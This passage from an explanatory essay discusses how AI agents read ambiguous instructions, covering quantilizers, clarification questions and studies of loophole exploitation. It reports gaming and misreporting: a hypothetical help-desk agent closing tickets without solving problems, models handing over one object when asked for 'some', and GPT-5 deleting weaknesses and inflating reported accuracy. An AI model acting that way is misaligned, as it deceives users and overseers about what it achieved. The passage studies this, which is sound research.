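Defenders of the rule answer that it permits more plans as the agent rules out hypotheses. This works only if the agent can learn without acting, or through actions the rule already permits. A lower bound also doesn't protect against realizability failing, which happens when the correct reading is missing from the list.

### Choosing from the top instead of the very top

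One cautious approach is to limit the search itself. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example was an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose utility function ignored whether it caused a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ over plans, for example the plans that people usually carry out. It ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one at random from those, in proportion to $D$. No plan can then be more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. For any cost $c(\pi)$ that is never negative, it follows that

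$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q} \, E_D[c].$$

The bound holds even if the utility function omits the cost. Suppose one in a thousand plans in the help desk's records closes tickets in bulk without solving the problems they report. The first column of results below shows the agent's gain from a correct reading if scores are normally distributed. The second shows the risk if the agent has adopted R2, which ranks the bulk closures highest.

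| Fraction kept, $q$ | Average score under a correct reading, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Chance of a bulk closure under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% |

Going from a tenth to a hundredth adds about half as much performance as the first step did, but makes the bad plan ten times as likely. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A person can safely take one at random without inspecting any, but optimizing as hard as possible might pick out the rotten one.

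The guarantee depends on the base distribution. Plans drawn from records of what competent staff did may be safe on average, but random keystrokes would rarely produce a useful plan, so even the best tenth would be mostly useless. The guarantee also weakens over a sequence of decisions. If the agent chooses from the top tenth at each of three steps, a harmful combination of steps can become a thousand times as likely as under the base distribution.

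Using a quantilizer to choose among readings would do little to protect the manager. Let the plausibilities be the base distribution and $q$ be one half. R2, R3 and R4 score highest and have a combined plausibility of 0.45, so only 0.05 of R1's plausibility falls in the top half. The agent would therefore adopt R1, the intended reading, 10 percent of the time. The agent does better if it quantilizes over plans that people have found acceptable.

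Limiting the search rules out good plans along with bad ones, so the agent performs worse even when its reading is right. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that weakening an agent's optimization across the board is unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent's training rewards it for planning, though that also lowers performance.

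Some alignment researchers object to the idea of an agent that searches for the plan with the highest evaluation. They compare a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about how highly his mother would rate his plans. At first the children behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans that involve the gym a little too highly, so the second child starts to spend time there. The smarter he gets, the more such errors he finds. The first child has no reason to look for them, because finding a plan that his mother overrates would not help him work hard.

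On this view, much of the optimizer's curse comes from designing an agent to compare every possible plan. People who choose among three research projects also misjudge them, but they seldom make a catastrophic error, because they consider only a few plans, all suggested by their own aims. An agent could choose its plans the same way.

Critics reply that the trouble lies with simple evaluations that are never updated and face an enormous search. They suggest that a grader built from many examples might tolerate errors in some of them. They also point out that any capable agent must select strongly among plans in some way, so its designers still need a reason to expect the selection to favour good outcomes. The objection to search does apply to the rule that searches readings and plans together and keeps the best pair. But limiting the search wouldn't help an agent that has already adopted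 R2, because closing every ticket is the obvious plan for an agent that cares only about closed tickets.

### When a question is worth its cost

The manager knows which reading is correct, so the agent could ask. A question is worth asking if the answer would, on average, improve the agent's choice of plan by enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

Without asking, the best of the four plans is working the cases, with an average of 0.41. If the manager names the reading, the agent can carry out that reading's best plan, so before it hears the answer it expects

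$$0.55(0.40) + 0.15(1.00) + 0.05(0.95) + 0.25(0.90) \approx 0.64.$$

The answer is therefore worth about 0.23 on the shared scale, more than half of what the staff can achieve by Friday under R1. A minute of the manager's time is surely worth less than that. Waiting for the answer need not delay the work, since the staff can start on the cases in the meantime.

An agent that simply adopted R2 because it scored highest would not see this. It treats R2 as correct and expects 1.00 from closing the tickets, so it calculates that an answer would add nothing and has no reason to check its reading.

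Narrower questions are worth less, and the one that removes the most uncertainty is not always the best.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want the customers' problems solved? (R1) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Would it be enough to reply to everyone? (R4) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Does a closed ticket count if the problem remains? (R2) | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The first question is the closest to an even split, so its answer carries the most information, but a "yes" leaves the plan unchanged and a "no" improves it only modestly. The second is worth twice as much, because a "yes" lets the agent score 0.90 by sending the replies. If the agent has already thought of sending replies and then working the cases, which averages 0.51, even the second question is worth nothing, because that plan does as well under every reading as the agent could do after hearing the answer.

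*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this calculation. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. The assistant then simulates the answers to possible questions, estimates how much better its action would be after each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a test of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked scored about 6 points lower than the one that calculated whether to ask.

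The method also accounts for corrections, since acting first can be better than asking if the user can easily fix a wrong answer. At the help desk, an unwanted automatic message is easy to correct with another, but nobody can recover complaints that customers never sent because the form was down. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users, so real people might find the questions more or less annoying than the researchers assumed. They also found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

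### Which readings language models choose

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) came closest to testing whether current models favour the reading that lets them score highest. They told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects, a word the model could take to mean one.

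Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66 percent. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash often did so too, while the Qwen models tended to give more. Llama and Gemini did understand the request, since they always answered, when asked directly, that the user wanted more than one object.

This resembles the case of a missing requirement. With 100 rings, the model can keep 99 if "some" means one and at most 98 if it means several, so the weaker reading has the higher achievable value. Models that gave one object did so whether they had 10 or 10,000, and regardless of what the objects were worth. Choi and colleagues contrast this with people, who would probably be more generous when less was at stake. But a rule that picks the highest score would behave the same way as the models, because it ignores the size of the margin, and so would a fixed habit of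 reading "some" as one.

Their other main test separates the two explanations. Each card-game rule has the form "if A and B or C, the player earns 10 points, otherwise 90", and the card in play meets the condition under one grouping of the words but not under the other. Each rule also appears with the payoffs reversed. A model that always groups the words the same way therefore gets the higher payoff half the time and scores 50 out of 100, while a model that always picks the grouping that earns more points scores 100. The stronger models generally scored above 50, but even Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the proprietary models, fell far short of 100, so the payoff influenced the reading without fully determining it.

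A tax-law version gave similar results, but many models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less, so a low-tax reading was not necessarily a loophole. In 36 short stories about requests from bosses, colleagues and subordinates, the models' use of loopholes did not consistently depend on who was asking.

In these experiments, the models were told to maximize something that conflicted with the user's request. The results show that some models will choose a convenient reading under those conditions, but not that models do so when given only the user's instruction. The models tested are also well behind those now in use. A later study, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), similarly gives models the task of finding profitable loopholes, this time in real regulations.

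More natural tests give mixed evidence. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes agents that operate a computer. When told to make sure that a proposal was accepted, GPT-5 deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37 to 95 percent. This fits an agent choosing a reading without the honesty requirement because the goal is then easier to reach. In another case, GPT-4.1 shared notes with a person the user hardly knew and left the access setting at "Full Access", which looks more like accepting a default than aiming for a high score. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either behavior occurs.

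In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran ten models 2,400 times in simulated public-service jobs. With open-ended instructions, the models read the records in 96.9 percent of runs but produced a document or took on a task of their own in only 18.7 percent. With an explicit task, they produced something in 86 percent of runs. Models that searched for the most achievable goal would presumably have found one more often.

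The choice can also be hard for users to see. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of conflicting roles with no rule about which took priority. The models often recognized the conflict when asked about it but rarely mentioned it while doing the task. They frequently favoured one role, though the result does not show that this preference depended on how much the model could achieve in each role.

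A direct test would keep an instruction's wording fixed and change only what the agent can do. Two groups of agents could get the manager's sentence, with only one group also getting a command that closes all tickets at once. Researchers would then ask both groups what the manager meant. If the agents with the command were more likely to treat closed tickets as the goal, achievable value would be affecting how they read the instruction. If both groups gave the same answers but the agents with the command still used it, they would be exploiting a loophole in an instruction they had understood.
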